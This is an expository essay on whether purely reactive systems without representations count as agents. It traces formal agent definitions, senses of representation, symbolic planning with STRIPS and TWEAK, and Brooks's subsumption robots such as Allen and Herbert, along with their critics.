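# Whether purely reactive systems without representations count as agents

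## The question, and the view of agency it challenged

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. Each action of a purely reactive system depends only on its current input. In the mid-1980s, researchers began to dispute whether such a system can be an agent. Most of them thought of an agent as something that holds beliefs and goals and reasons from them to actions. But roboticists such as Rodney Brooks at MIT were building machines that moved around competently with no central model of the world, symbolic beliefs or stored plans, and people soon called those machines agents too.

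The word "agent" had no fixed meaning that could settle the matter, and it still has none. In their survey *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers in general. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, gives roughly the definition above and adds that in recent years researchers have allowed that systems can be agentic to different degrees.

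### A robot that only backs away

A small robot can steer away from objects using only a wheel, a motor and a proximity sensor on each side. Each sensor's output rises as an object comes nearer, and a wire carries that output to the motor on the same side. When an object approaches on the left, the left wheel turns faster than the right, and the robot turns right, away from the object. When nothing is near, it stands still. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles of this sort in 1984. *Reactive Agents* (Blair, 2018), a set of university lecture slides, shows four of them, labelled fear, hate, love and curiosity. These labels are an observer's descriptions of vehicles that contain only sensors, motors and wires.

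Asking whether the robot is an agent raises three separate questions. The first is how well it performs, which one can measure by counting its collisions in a busy corridor. The second is whether anything in it represents the people in the corridor, which is harder to answer because it depends on what counts as a representation. The third is whether it is an agent, which depends on the standard for agency, and in particular on whether that standard requires representations.

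Whether a machine performs well, whether it has representations, and whether it is an agent are separate questions. A robot might avoid every obstacle without representing any of them, and a robot whose program is full of symbols might still hit a wall. So good performance doesn't prove that a machine lacks representations. If a machine does lack them, we can conclude that it isn't an agent only if we can show that agents need representations.

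By some standards, the robot is clearly an agent. *Computational Intelligence and Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include worms, thermostats, airplanes and society. A standard that mentions goals is harder to apply because it raises the question of whose goals they are. Another textbook treatment, *Agents Situated in Environments*, says that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as a pleasant room temperature, though it arguably does not know that these are its preferences. It adds that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. The robot that backs away likewise has an implicit goal, keeping clear of things, which only its designer or an observer can state, but it has no explicit goal, meaning one that the system itself stores and consults.

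### Reactive, history-based and state-based systems

The phrase "purely reactive" has an exact meaning, which Michael Wooldridge set out in the opening chapter of a textbook, Weiss (1999), *Multiagent Systems*. Let S be the set of states the environment can be in, P the set of percepts (the inputs the system can receive) and A the set of actions it can take. A function see : S → P gives the percept that each state of the environment produces. The designs then differ in what the choice of action depends on:

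- purely reactive: action : P → A
- history-based: action : P* → A, where P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts
- state-based: next : I × P → I, together with action : I → A, where I is the set of internal states

A purely reactive system chooses each action from its current percept alone. A history-based system can use everything it has sensed so far. A state-based system combines each new percept with its current internal state to compute a new state, then acts on that new state. Internal state here means anything the system keeps over time that can change what it does, whether or not it represents something in the world.

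Wooldridge's example of a purely reactive system is a thermostat with two percepts, "too cold" and "temperature OK", which turns the heating on at the first and off at the second. He then adds a second fact to its environment, whether John Major is Prime Minister. The environment now has four states, but the thermostat still has only two percepts, so no action function can make its behaviour depend on who is Prime Minister. A purely reactive system is therefore limited by what its sensors can distinguish, quite apart from its lack of memory.

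Many household thermostats are not purely reactive. To stop the heating from flicking on and off, the manufacturer sets two thresholds, so that the heating goes on when the room falls below, say, 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. At 20 degrees, the heating is on if the room has been warming up from 18 and off if it has been cooling down from 22. A function from the current percept to an action has only one output for 20 degrees, so it cannot describe this device. A state-based design needs one bit of memory to behave this way.

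Any purely reactive system is a history-based system that ignores everything except the last percept. The thermostat with two thresholds is history-based but has no purely reactive equivalent, so purely reactive systems are a proper subset of history-based systems.

State-based and history-based systems, by contrast, are equal in power. Any state-based system's action is a function of its percept history, because running the percepts through the *next* function gives the current state, which determines the action. Any history-based system can be made state-based by storing the whole percept sequence as the internal state and having *next* add each new percept to the end. This requires memory that can grow without limit. Every real robot has a fixed amount of memory, so it falls somewhere between the one-bit thermostat and the full history-based class.

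Whether a robot counts as purely reactive also depends on its sensors. A robot with a distance sensor can back away from nearby objects, but it cannot tell from the current reading alone whether an object is approaching. It would have to store the previous reading and compare the two, which requires internal state. A robot with a sensor that measures speed of approach directly doesn't need that state, because the current percept already includes this information. The two robots can therefore behave identically even though only the second is purely reactive.

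Many of the machines in the dispute had a reactive architecture, a design without a central symbolic world model or complex symbolic reasoning, but were not purely reactive. Brooks built his from finite-state machines, which by definition keep some state. An argument against systems with no memory at all therefore does not automatically apply to them.

### Three senses of representation

A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, but "stands for" is hard to define. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh calls the concept of representation a sore spot in the study of mind. In a critique of Brooks, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), he distinguishes several things that people on both sides had conflated.

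In the weakest sense, a state represents whatever it covaries with. The voltage on the backing-away robot's left wire rises as things on the left get closer, so it represents how close they are. Kirsh observes that Brooks's robots were full of wires whose signals covaried with edges and with movements of the robot's own hand, and that if covariation is enough, Brooks accepted representations too. In this sense, almost every system that senses has representations, including a thermostat.

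A stronger sense of representation requires a state that the system computes and then uses in later processing, though the state need not be a symbol. For example, a vision program may turn an image into a map of edges, textures or depths. The map contains explicit information about the scene, but the program uses it in only one phase of visual processing. It cannot store an edge in long-term memory as a fact or apply "edge" to another object in another context.

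In the strongest sense, a representation is a combinable symbol. Its parts can be recombined into new representations, and its meaning depends on the meanings of those parts and their arrangement, a requirement Kirsh takes from the logician Gottlob Frege. Such symbols support predication, which means saying something about something. A creature with the concept *red* can grasp that both apples and paint can be red, and can consider combinations that do not exist. Kirsh allows that a system might have this capacity without identifiable tokens moving about inside it, so failing to find symbols in the machinery would not prove that the system lacks the capacity.

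The robot in the corridor has representations in the first sense only. A roboticist's claim to have done without representations is trivially false in the covariation sense, and usually both true and interesting in the symbolic sense. For edge maps and similar intermediate states, whether the claim is true depends on the particular machine. Kirsh finds Brooks unclear about these intermediate cases, because Brooks's rhetoric is aimed at symbols but worded broadly enough to cover every explicit intermediate state.

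Having memory is also different from covarying with the world or representing it. The robot's wires covary with the world but store nothing. A timer that makes a machine turn left every ten seconds does keep state from moment to moment, but that state need not stand for anything in the room.

### The symbolic account of action

The view that these machines challenged rests on symbols that can be combined into expressions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated it most boldly in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a physical machine that contains expressions built from symbols, together with processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. They hypothesised that being such a system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. This means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to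 be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent.

They offered this as an empirical hypothesis, which a counterexample could refute. A robot that avoids people in a corridor is not a counterexample, because nobody would call it generally intelligent. The hypothesis also does not concern agency, so one could accept it and still call the robot an unintelligent agent, though in practice people treated intelligence and agency together.

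A second essay in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Kirsh (1991), *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, describes the working assumption behind much of the field as the view that cognition is inference. On this view, an intelligent skill has two parts. One is a knowledge base, a store of statements about some domain. The other is an inference engine, a general program that draws conclusions from statements about the current situation and some of the stored knowledge, ending in directives for action. The engine is simple and the same for every domain, so the hard part is finding out what an agent has to know. Newell had made knowledge a topic in its own right in his 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as Newell (1981), *The Knowledge Level*.

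Researchers had good reasons to store knowledge as statements. Kirsh reports that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson argued that a machine can use a stored statement for purposes its designer never foresaw, that a statement is easier to modify than knowledge built into a program, and that statements help machines communicate with people and with one another. A wire from a sensor to a motor has none of these advantages. Supporters of milder versions of this view could agree that some knowledge is better compiled into procedures, so that a system acts *as if* it were inferring without making explicit inferences.

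STRIPS, the planner that Richard Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, shows how action comes out of such a system. It represents a situation as a set of facts and an action as an operator with three lists: preconditions, which must hold before the action; an add list of facts that the action makes true; and a delete list of facts that it makes false. The original program allowed complicated logical formulas in these lists. Later researchers cut them down to simple facts, because it was hard to say exactly what the richer version meant, as Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) explain in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*. In the simplified form, applying an operator to a state S gives the new state

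S′ = (S − delete list) ∪ add list

A small problem with three blocks shows the method at work. Block c sits on block a, and a and b stand on the table. The goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. Only one block may move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Two operators suffice:

- unstack(x, y) moves x from y to the table. Preconditions: on(x, y), clear(x). Add: table(x), clear(y). Delete: on(x, y).
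- stack(x, y) moves x from the table onto y. Preconditions: table(x), clear(x), clear(y). Add: on(x, y). Delete: table(x), clear(y).

| Step | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | on(c, a), table(a), table(b), clear(b), clear(c) |
| unstack(c, a) | table(a), table(b), table(c), clear(a), clear(b), clear(c) |
| stack(b, c) | on(b, c), table(a), table(c), clear(a), clear(b) |
| stack(a, b) | on(a, b), on(b, c), table(c), clear(a) |

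The last line contains both goal facts, so the three operators in that order are a plan. The planner has found it by changing only sentences, without moving a block.

The hard part is choosing the order of the moves. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, uses this problem, known as the Sussman anomaly, to show why a planner cannot achieve the two halves of the goal separately. If b goes onto c first, a is stuck under c and cannot move. If c comes off and a goes onto b first, b is stuck under a and cannot go onto c. A planner has to work out how its subgoals interfere before it acts, and the stored model lets it do so.

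Genesereth and Nilsson put this picture into a general theory of agents in the last chapter of their textbook, *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), which presents agent designs in order of increasing complexity. The simplest are tropistic agents, whose actions depend only on the present stimulus. They are named after the tropisms by which plants grow towards light. Hysteretic agents have internal state, like the thermostat with two thresholds. In knowledge-level agents, the internal state is a database of sentences, and a stepped variety also counts its cycles. Deliberate agents, the most complex, use logical inference on the database to derive what to do.

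In 1987, the leading textbook of the logical school already called the simplest, memoryless systems "agents", so proponents of reactive robots did not have to argue for the word. It was still an open question whether any such system deserved the name in more than a technical sense.

Wooldridge based his own formal model on that chapter, and his account of deliberate agents in Weiss shows how the top rung works. The designer writes rules from which the system can prove statements of the form Do(a), meaning that a is the action to take. On each cycle, the system tries to prove Do(a) for each available action in turn and performs the first one for which it succeeds. If every proof fails, it looks for an action that the rules do not forbid, and if there is none, it does nothing.

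His example is a robot that cleans a room divided into a three-by-three grid. It has two percepts, dirt and no dirt, and it can go forward, turn right or suck. Its database records its position and direction. One of its rules is that if the robot and dirt are both at (x, y), then Do(suck). Other rules steer it round the room.

A purely reactive version of this robot could not clean the whole room. With two percepts and three actions, there are only nine possible designs. The robot must suck when it detects dirt to clean anything, so the only remaining choice is its one fixed response to a clean floor. If that response is to go forward, the robot cleans at most the first column and then pushes against the wall. If it is to turn or suck, the robot never leaves its square. The deliberate robot's advantage here comes from its memory, and the logic is incidental. Because the route is fixed, a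 counter that advances by one at each move would take the robot round the room just as well, without any logical sentences.

Philosophy supplied a further reason to think that agents need concepts. On the received view, as Kirsh describes it, an action differs from a mere movement such as a twitch or a wince because the agent knows what it is doing. The agent understands the action under some description, and that description partly determines which action it is. Raising an arm may be a goodbye or a stretch, depending on the agent's intention and the social setting. The agent need not think about the description consciously. Fluent speakers are unaware of assembling their sentences, yet nobody could explain what they say without mentioning their concepts and beliefs. According to Kirsh, AI researchers adopted this view in a computational form, in which an agent acts only after planning and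 plans by drawing on a vast stock of largely unconscious beliefs.

By this test, the robot in the corridor moves but does not act, because it does not understand the description "avoiding people" that we apply to it. However, a praying mantis that catches a fly would not be acting either, since Kirsh himself is certain that mantises have no concepts. He also thinks that newborn babies largely lack them.

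The test does not clearly favour the planner either. Kirsh points out in his other essay that a machine does not grasp the concept *on* merely because its memory contains a structure with that name; the structure must also play the right part in the machine's reasoning, perception and action. The blocks-world planner can combine on(a, b) with other facts and may still understand blocks no better than the two-wheeled robot understands people. If action requires understanding, many symbolic systems of the period may not count as acting either.

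### Symbols in time, and reasoning in time

The dispute began with an engineering problem. The table above starts from a list of facts, but a robot starts from a camera image, which must be turned into facts such as on(c, a) and clear(b) before the blocks move. In Weiss, written more than a decade after the first reactive robots, Wooldridge still described this translation as an essentially unsolved problem after decades of work. He added that change over time is extraordinarily hard to represent in logic. The backing-away robot avoids both problems because it sends its sensor reading to the motor unchanged.

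Reasoning also takes time. Suppose that a deliberate agent reads the scene at time t₁ and finishes proving at t₂ which action was best at t₁. Wooldridge calls an agent that then takes this action calculatively rational. This works if the world does not change in the meantime. But if someone sets a cup on block b while the planner is working, the database still contains clear(b), and the plan fails at its second step, stack(b, c), because b can no longer be moved. With full first-order logic, the search for a proof may never end. Designers can restrict the logic to gain speed, but they then lose the clear meaning that made logic attractive.

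David Chapman, then a graduate student at MIT, made it clearer how bad this was in principle. His results are usually dated to 1987, when he published them as a journal article, but they were already in his 1985 report. He had wanted a planner as a component for something else and tried to copy NOAH, then the state of the art. After reading its description four times and failing at three attempts, he had a program that worked, but he didn't understand why. So he set out to build a planner, TWEAK, that he could prove correct.

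TWEAK keeps an incomplete plan, in which the order of some steps is still open, and narrows it down by adding constraints. An incomplete plan can have exponentially many completions, but Chapman found a way to check, in time polynomial in the plan's size, whether a fact must hold at a given point in all of them. He proved that TWEAK's plans are correct and that it finds a plan whenever one exists. In *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, Kambhampati and Nau later found a flaw in how he related what *must* hold to what *may* hold, but it did not invalidate the part about what must hold or TWEAK itself.

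TWEAK relied on a restricted language. Its operators could mention only simple facts, and an action's effects could not vary with the situation in which it was performed. Chapman wrote that these restrictions made it impossible even to represent most domains. He proved that if effects may depend on the situation, the check that had been fast becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as plans grow. He also proved that if effects may be a function of the situation, planning becomes undecidable, even from a finite starting situation. No program can then tell, for every problem, whether a plan exists. He concluded that efficient general-purpose planning with a more expressive language was probably impossible.

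Chapman's undecidability proof concerns languages with function symbols, which can name infinitely many objects. Erol and colleagues showed that some readers had wrongly taken it to be about actions with conditional effects, such as a switch that turns a lamp on if it is off. Conditional effects make Chapman's check on incomplete plans harder, but they do not make it harder to determine whether a plan exists. Planning is always decidable in a language with no function symbols and finitely many named objects, which is enough to describe blocks on a table.

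Even a decidable planning problem can be impractical to solve. If the operators are part of the input and may delete facts, deciding whether a plan exists can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This is the worst case for planners that must accept any domain, and particular domains can be much easier. Erol and colleagues mention an interaction between subgoals that researchers had expected to cause trouble but that proved easy to handle in the blocks world.

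One of their results bears directly on reactive systems. Planning takes constant time if the set of basic facts is finite and the operators are fixed in advance. Only finitely many problems can then arise, so a designer can work out all the answers beforehand and store them. For the three-block tower, a machine that could see the whole arrangement would need just three rules: if c is on a, move c to the table; if all three blocks are on the table, put b on c; if b is on c and a is on the table, put a on b. This purely reactive machine would build the tower without a plan, and would put block a back if someone knocked it off the top.

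The designer has reasoned about the subgoals, and the goal is not represented anywhere in the machine. The approach also depends on sensors that detect the whole arrangement and on a world with few enough possible situations to list. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts give more than a billion situations. Researchers had to build a robot to find out whether one could manage in a real building with far fewer rules and much cruder sensors.

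## Robots without a central model, 1985–1991

Early mobile robots planned their movements much as the blocks-world planner did. Shakey at SRI in California, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse each used sensor data to build a model of their surroundings. A planner then found a path through the model, and the robot tried to follow it. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, calls this sequence sense-model-plan-act. The robots used the most powerful computers available and worked in simplified rooms where almost nothing moved, but they were still very slow. They spent most of their computing time on perception and modelling, and little on planning. The Cart failed when the sun moved because the shifting shadows caused errors in its estimate of its position.

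Brooks concluded that a complete internal model of the world is impossible to obtain, and that agents can act competently without one. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), he proposed another way to organise a robot's control program. He meant it for a robot that would wander his laboratory's offices and map them, but at first he demonstrated it only on a detailed simulation. By the journal version of March 1986, it was controlling a real robot.

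### Layers, wires and timers

In a sense-model-plan-act robot, perception, modelling and planning each do only part of the job, so the robot can't do anything until all of them work. In his subsumption architecture, Brooks instead divided the program into layers by activity. One layer keeps the robot from hitting things, another makes it wander, and so on. Because each layer connects sensing to action, the robot can run with the lowest layer alone, and its builders can test that layer in a real room before they add the next.

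In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) describes each layer as a network of small machines that he calls augmented finite state machines. An ordinary finite state machine is always in one of a fixed list of states and follows rules for moving between them. Brooks added timers and a few registers, which store incoming messages. A new message overwrites the register's previous contents. When a message arrives or a timer runs out, the machine may change state. Depending on its state, it waits for an event, tests its registers to choose between two next states, or computes a result from them and sends it to an output or back to a register. Some registers receive sensor readings directly, and some outputs command the motors.

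The machines share no memory and communicate only through wires that the designer lays down in advance. The first robot, Allen, used wires simulated on a separate computer, while a later one, Herbert, used physical copper wires.

When the designer adds a layer, its machines tap into the existing wires in one of two ways:

- Inhibition acts on an output. While inhibiting messages arrive, nothing that the machine sends along that wire gets through.
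- Suppression acts on an input. The new message blocks the original and takes its place, and the receiving machine treats it as if it had come from the usual source.

In the version Brooks describes in 1990, each such message holds the wire for two ticks of a clock, and on most of the robots a tick lasted 0.04 seconds. A higher layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the lower layer's messages get through again after about 0.08 seconds, and the robot goes back to its simpler behaviour. In earlier versions, each message gave control for a longer period, which the designer had to specify.

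When connecting the wires, the designer decides which layer overrides which. No part of the program compares the layers' outputs and picks the best one.

### Allen, and a person in its way

Allen had a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes, and odometry, which uses the turning of the wheels to estimate how far the robot has travelled. The 1986 paper and Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describe three layers of control.

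Allen's avoidance layer read all twelve sonars every second. It treated each echo as an object that pushed the robot away with a force inversely proportional to the square of its distance, and added the twelve forces as vectors. If the total was large enough, the robot turned in that direction and drove off. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it while it was driving forward. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody came near, and then scurry away.

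The wandering layer generated a new random heading about every ten seconds. It treated this heading as an attractive force, added it to the repulsive forces, and used the sum to suppress the avoidance layer's direction. The robot could therefore wander while still avoiding obstacles, and the halt reflex worked as before.

The exploring layer used the sonars to look for a distant place and produced a heading towards it, which suppressed the random heading. The avoidance forces were still added in, so the robot often moved in a different direction from that heading. The lower layers did not report these detours, so the exploring layer used odometry to estimate the robot's actual path and sent down corrected headings.

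An example with invented numbers shows how the layers combine when a person steps into Allen's way. Suppose the robot is heading down a corridor, the pull of its heading has strength 2, and the pushes from the two walls cancel out. A person steps out one metre away, 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead. At that distance, the push from the person has strength 1 and points backwards and to the left. Added to the forward pull, it gives a direction about 24 degrees to the left of the original course, so Allen starts to curve around the person. If the person comes within half a metre, the push rises to 4 and the sum points 126 degrees to the left, so the robot turns around and retreats. If the person steps directly in front instead, the reflex stops the wheels first.

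When the person leaves, the push disappears at the next sonar reading. Odometry shows that Allen is now left of its intended line, so the exploring layer sends a heading slightly to the right until the robot is back on course.

An observer would probably say that Allen noticed a person, decided to go around them and then remembered where it was going. The program has no category for people, and a person and a filing cabinet at the same distance produce the same force. It also never compares going left with going right. But it does store the direction of the distant place and an estimate of the robot's path, so "remembered" is at least partly true of the machinery.

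### Creatures as agents

In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks said he wanted to build completely autonomous mobile agents that live alongside people and that people see as intelligent beings in their own right. He called such agents Creatures and set four requirements for them. A Creature must respond appropriately and in good time to changes around it. It must be robust, so that a small change in the world does not make it collapse completely. It must maintain several goals and change which ones it pursues as circumstances change. It must also do something in the world, or have some purpose in being.

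The four requirements concern what a Creature does, with no reference to beliefs, symbols or reasoning, so anyone who accepts them as a standard for agency also accepts that a system can be an agent without a symbolic model. Allen meets them modestly. It copes with people moving around, keeps avoiding obstacles when its upper layers are absent, and alternates between exploring and getting out of the way.

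The requirement to have goals is the most contentious, because each layer's goal is implicit, like the backing-away robot's goal of keeping clear of things. Brooks emphasised in 1990 that behaviour that looks goal-directed emerges from interactions between simpler behaviours that are not goal-directed. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, objects that Allen's avoidance was designed in and did not emerge. He is right, since Brooks programmed avoidance directly. Returning to the line after a detour is a better example of emergence, because it depends on two layers and a person who happens to be in the way. However, the exploring layer stores a heading and acts to reduce the difference between that heading and the robot's actual path. This is close to having an explicit goal, in the limited sense that a thermostat with a resettable target temperature has one.

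Brooks applied similar reasoning to central control, holding that a Creature is a collection of competing behaviours and that only an observer attributes a central representation or controller to it. This leaves open what makes the collection a single agent. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks regrets that some researchers call a whole robot an agent while others, following Marvin Minsky, use the word for semi-independent components inside one creature. In Minsky's sense, Allen would be a small society of agents. The best reason to count Allen as a single agent is that all its layers move the same body and its wiring settles their conflicts, so the robot does one thing at a time.

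Brooks also wrote that these robots have no variables to fill in and no rules to select when they act (quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, 2020). "There are no choices to be made," he says, and to a large extent the state of the world determines what the Creature does.

Many people think that an agent is something that chooses its actions. On that view, if Brooks was right that his robots make no choices, they seem not to be agents. However, a planner's action is determined too, since a planning program with no random element will produce the same plan every time it is given the same database and goal. The planner differs from Allen in that it represents several possible actions and compares where they lead before it performs one. Allen also has several possible actions, but it adds up the forces and drives in the direction of the sum. Allen is therefore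 not an agent if choosing means comparing alternatives. It is one if choosing means only that a system can act in different ways and its situation determines which, but so is a thermostat.

Brooks was careful to say "to a large extent". Allen generated its random headings internally, and its corrections depended on where it had been, so two copies of the robot in the same spot with identical sonar readings could drive off in different directions.

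### How reactive the robots were

The robot Allen was not purely reactive. It would choose a new heading every ten seconds, even in an empty room where its readings never changed, and it tracked how far it had strayed from its course. A function from the current percept to an action cannot do either.

Tom and Jerry, two identical toy cars fitted with sensors by Brooks's group, came closer to being purely reactive. Each car had three infrared proximity sensors at the front and one at the back, and each sensor gave a single bit showing whether something was within a set distance. The whole three-layer program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates, and every wire in it carried one bit. The bottom layer avoided obstacles, the middle layer made the car wander, and the top layer made it follow moving things. When the top layer found a target, it suppressed the wandering and steered the car towards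 the target, while the bottom layer stopped the car just short of a collision. Neither the top nor the bottom layer had any information about the other, but together they made the car chase things without hitting them.

Four one-bit sensors can produce only sixteen different percepts, so a purely reactive Tom would be a table with sixteen rows. Such a table could handle the simplest kind of avoidance. But it would have only one row for "nothing nearby", so the car would have to do the same thing whenever nothing was nearby. To wander in varying directions, it needs a timer, a counter or some other source of variation. To detect that an object is moving, it also has to compare readings from different moments. So even Tom and Jerry probably kept some state, though very little.

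Herbert was far more complicated, but it kept its behaviours more strictly separate than the other robots did. It was designed to collect empty drink cans from people's desks. It had 24 small processors, 30 infrared proximity sensors, an arm, and a laser system that produced a depth image of the scene ahead every second. Brooks reports that the modules that generated its behaviour had no internal communication with each other. Each received sensor data and sent its output to a network that settled conflicts over control of the motors.

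The modules coordinated through their effects on the world. One behaviour detected something shaped like a can and turned the robot until its arm was lined up with it. It did not signal to the arm that a can was there. Instead, the behaviours that controlled the arm monitored the wheels and began moving the arm once the wheels had stopped. Other behaviours then searched for the can with sensors on the hand and positioned the two fingers on either side of it. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which triggered a reflex that closed the hand. If a person put a can into the hand, the same reflex closed it and the arm retracted with the can.

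Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A stored record of whether a robot's wheels are turning can go out of date, but sensing the wheels gives their current state. However, the same state can have more than one cause. Wheels also stop when something blocks the robot's way, so a rule that starts the arm whenever they stop would start it then too, unless the rule used further information. An engineer named Hartley ran into this problem with his own subsumption robot. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, quotes his report that communicating through the world rarely proved useful, because very similar states could mean different things in different contexts.

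The grasp reflex is purely reactive. The arm's trigger is not quite purely reactive, because the robot can detect that a wheel has stopped only by comparing successive counts of the wheel's rotation. Tom and Jerry therefore came closest to being purely reactive, but none of the four robots clearly was, although all had a reactive architecture.

### Whether they lacked representations

Internal state need not represent anything, but Allen's did more than keep time. It included an estimate of the robot's path that was meant to match where the robot had been. Other parts of the program used this estimate to correct the course, and it could be wrong, for example if a wheel slipped. It was a usable non-symbolic state of the kind Kirsh places between covariation and symbols. It was neither a combinable symbol nor much of a world model, because it contained nothing about the room and could not be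 used to predict what would happen if the robot turned left.

The force that pushed Allen away from people was another such state, since the robot computed it from sonar readings and then used it to steer. Brooks himself calls the scheme of repulsive forces the robot's "internal representation". Müller complains that Brooks never explains in what sense the scheme is a representation.

In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks had taken a stronger position. He wrote that one could say at most that one process passed a number to another, and he argued that these numbers differed from standard representations in too many ways to count even as implicit ones. By 1991 he complained that critics had misread him. In a passage from *Intelligence Without Reason*, reproduced in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he says that he rejected traditional representation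 schemes and explicit goals inside the machine, but that there can be "representations which are partial models of the world". By then his group had also built Toto, a robot that made and used maps. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks lists representations, expectations, plans and goals among the things that the new kind of robot had used, though not in their traditional central role.

The title "Intelligence without Representation" is therefore stronger than the position Brooks went on to defend. His robot Allen had no central model and no combinable symbols, but it did have states that covaried with the world, including at least two that it computed and used.

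Müller thinks the argument about representation misses what was new in these robots. He distinguishes three cases. Smoke carries information about fire because someone can infer one from the other. A grade of F on an exam represents failure for the people who use it. A pattern of brain activity may represent heat on a fingertip because that is its function, whether or not anyone interprets it, but Müller leaves open whether anything represents in this way.

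He then applies the distinction to a conventional AI program. If a programmer stores the number 20 in a register and says that it is a robot's position, the number represents a position for the programmer, but for the machine it is a pattern of switches that causes other patterns. The same holds for the settings inside Allen, except that nobody finds them easy to read. Müller concludes that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that they differ from it in having no central control. Allen has no equivalent of the single process that, in a traditional system, takes in all the information, works on the model and issues the commands.

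Müller's argument corrects the common picture that one side had representations and the other did not. But it concerns whether anything in a machine has meaning for the machine, and two systems can be alike in that respect but differ in structure. The blocks-world planner can replace b with c in on(a, b) and work out what would follow, while Allen cannot do anything comparable with its sum of forces. That difference affects what each system can do even if, as Müller holds, neither understands anything. Central control and combinable symbols are therefore separate features, and Allen lacks both.

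Müller sees no argument that intelligent action requires a central controller. He suggests that philosophers and AI researchers expected a controller because they pictured the mind as an inner agent that works on representations. He makes an exception for conscious agents. Someone who says "I am the one who does the planning" claims to be aware of their decisions and responsible for them, and Müller thinks this kind of agency does require a central "I", though he admits that this is close to a tautology. On his view, a robot like Allen could be an intelligent agent but not a conscious or responsible one.

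### Promises and results

The plan for the first robot, Allen, was much more conventional than the later slogans. Brooks listed eight levels of competence for it: avoiding objects, wandering, exploring, building a map and planning routes, noticing changes in its surroundings, reasoning about the world, making and carrying out plans to change it, and reasoning about how objects behave. Allen reached the third level, exploring, but the layers were meant to lead up to reasoning. Brooks attacked representation only later, and Gat points out that the 1986 paper presents subsumption as compatible with the traditional approach.

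Brooks also set himself the goal of insect-level intelligence within two years, and he had an evolutionary argument for starting with insects. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he points out that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while humans in roughly their present form are only about 2.5 million years old. Movement and sensing took most of that time to evolve, he argues, so they must be the hard part, and reasoning must be fairly simple once they are in place. He considers the reply that progress sped up because symbols had evolved, which would make symbols the crucial step, and answers that robots controlled by symbols had performed worse than his. This supports starting with perception and movement, but it doesn't show that reasoning will be easy to add later. How long something took to evolve is also only weak evidence of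 how hard it is to engineer.

The robots moved well. Gat, who designed competing architectures at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, credits subsumption with dramatic early success at getting around without collisions, and remembers its robots zipping around the lab while the planning robots were still computing. Genghis, a six-legged walker that weighed one kilogram, was the most like an insect. It had twelve motors and no central record of where its body or even any single leg was. Successive layers let it stand, walk, adjust to rough ground, lift its feet over obstacles and follow people by their body heat, and Brooks says his group never had to change a finished layer to add a new one. Genghis walked somewhat like an insect, but insects also find food, mate and, in many species, find their way home, and Brooks gave no test for whether a robot had reached their level.

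Herbert's results were more mixed. Brooks reports that it could avoid obstacles, follow walls, recognise objects shaped like drink cans, and find and pick up cans on cluttered desks. Gat calls these capabilities impressive even by the standards of 1998 and says no subsumption robot had matched Herbert since. But he adds that it was very unreliable and that there is no record of it completing a whole can-collecting trip without a fault. Gat had a stake in the comparison, since the more reliable robots he sets against Herbert came from his own side. One of them collected styrofoam coffee cups, though he concedes that Herbert was much more ambitious. Still, demonstrating each skill separately falls short of the full task Herbert was meant to perform.

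In 1990 Brooks listed the problems that his approach would soon have to solve. The first was how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together productively, and another was how to combine information from several senses when a task demanded it. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, he concedes that nothing built up to then came close to what many people had dreamed of. He moved on from artificial insects without perfecting one. In *Building Brains for Bodies* (1993), he and Stein announced a system with vision, hearing, speech and hands that would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience, and they hoped it would help explain human cognition. Five years later, Gat wrote that the project, called Cog, had produced no published results.

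The record supports the claim that a robot can move through a busy building quickly and safely without a central model. It does not establish whether the same design can perform the tasks in the upper half of Brooks's list.

### Whether an agent needs a body

Brooks also argued that AI should begin with physical robots. He said that when researchers type facts into a program, they have already done the hardest part by deciding what in the scene matters and what to call it. A robot has to get everything it knows from its sensors and express every goal in movement, so its builders can't skip this step.

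Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted that AI should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that these had to be physical. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), he called robotics neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He argued that operating systems and databases are also real environments, where researchers can run experiments cheaply without first solving problems of vision and motor control that he considered peripheral. He called agents in such environments softbots. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994), Etzioni and Weld described one that used mail, file transfer and remote login as its effectors and early internet search services such as archie and gopher as its sensors.

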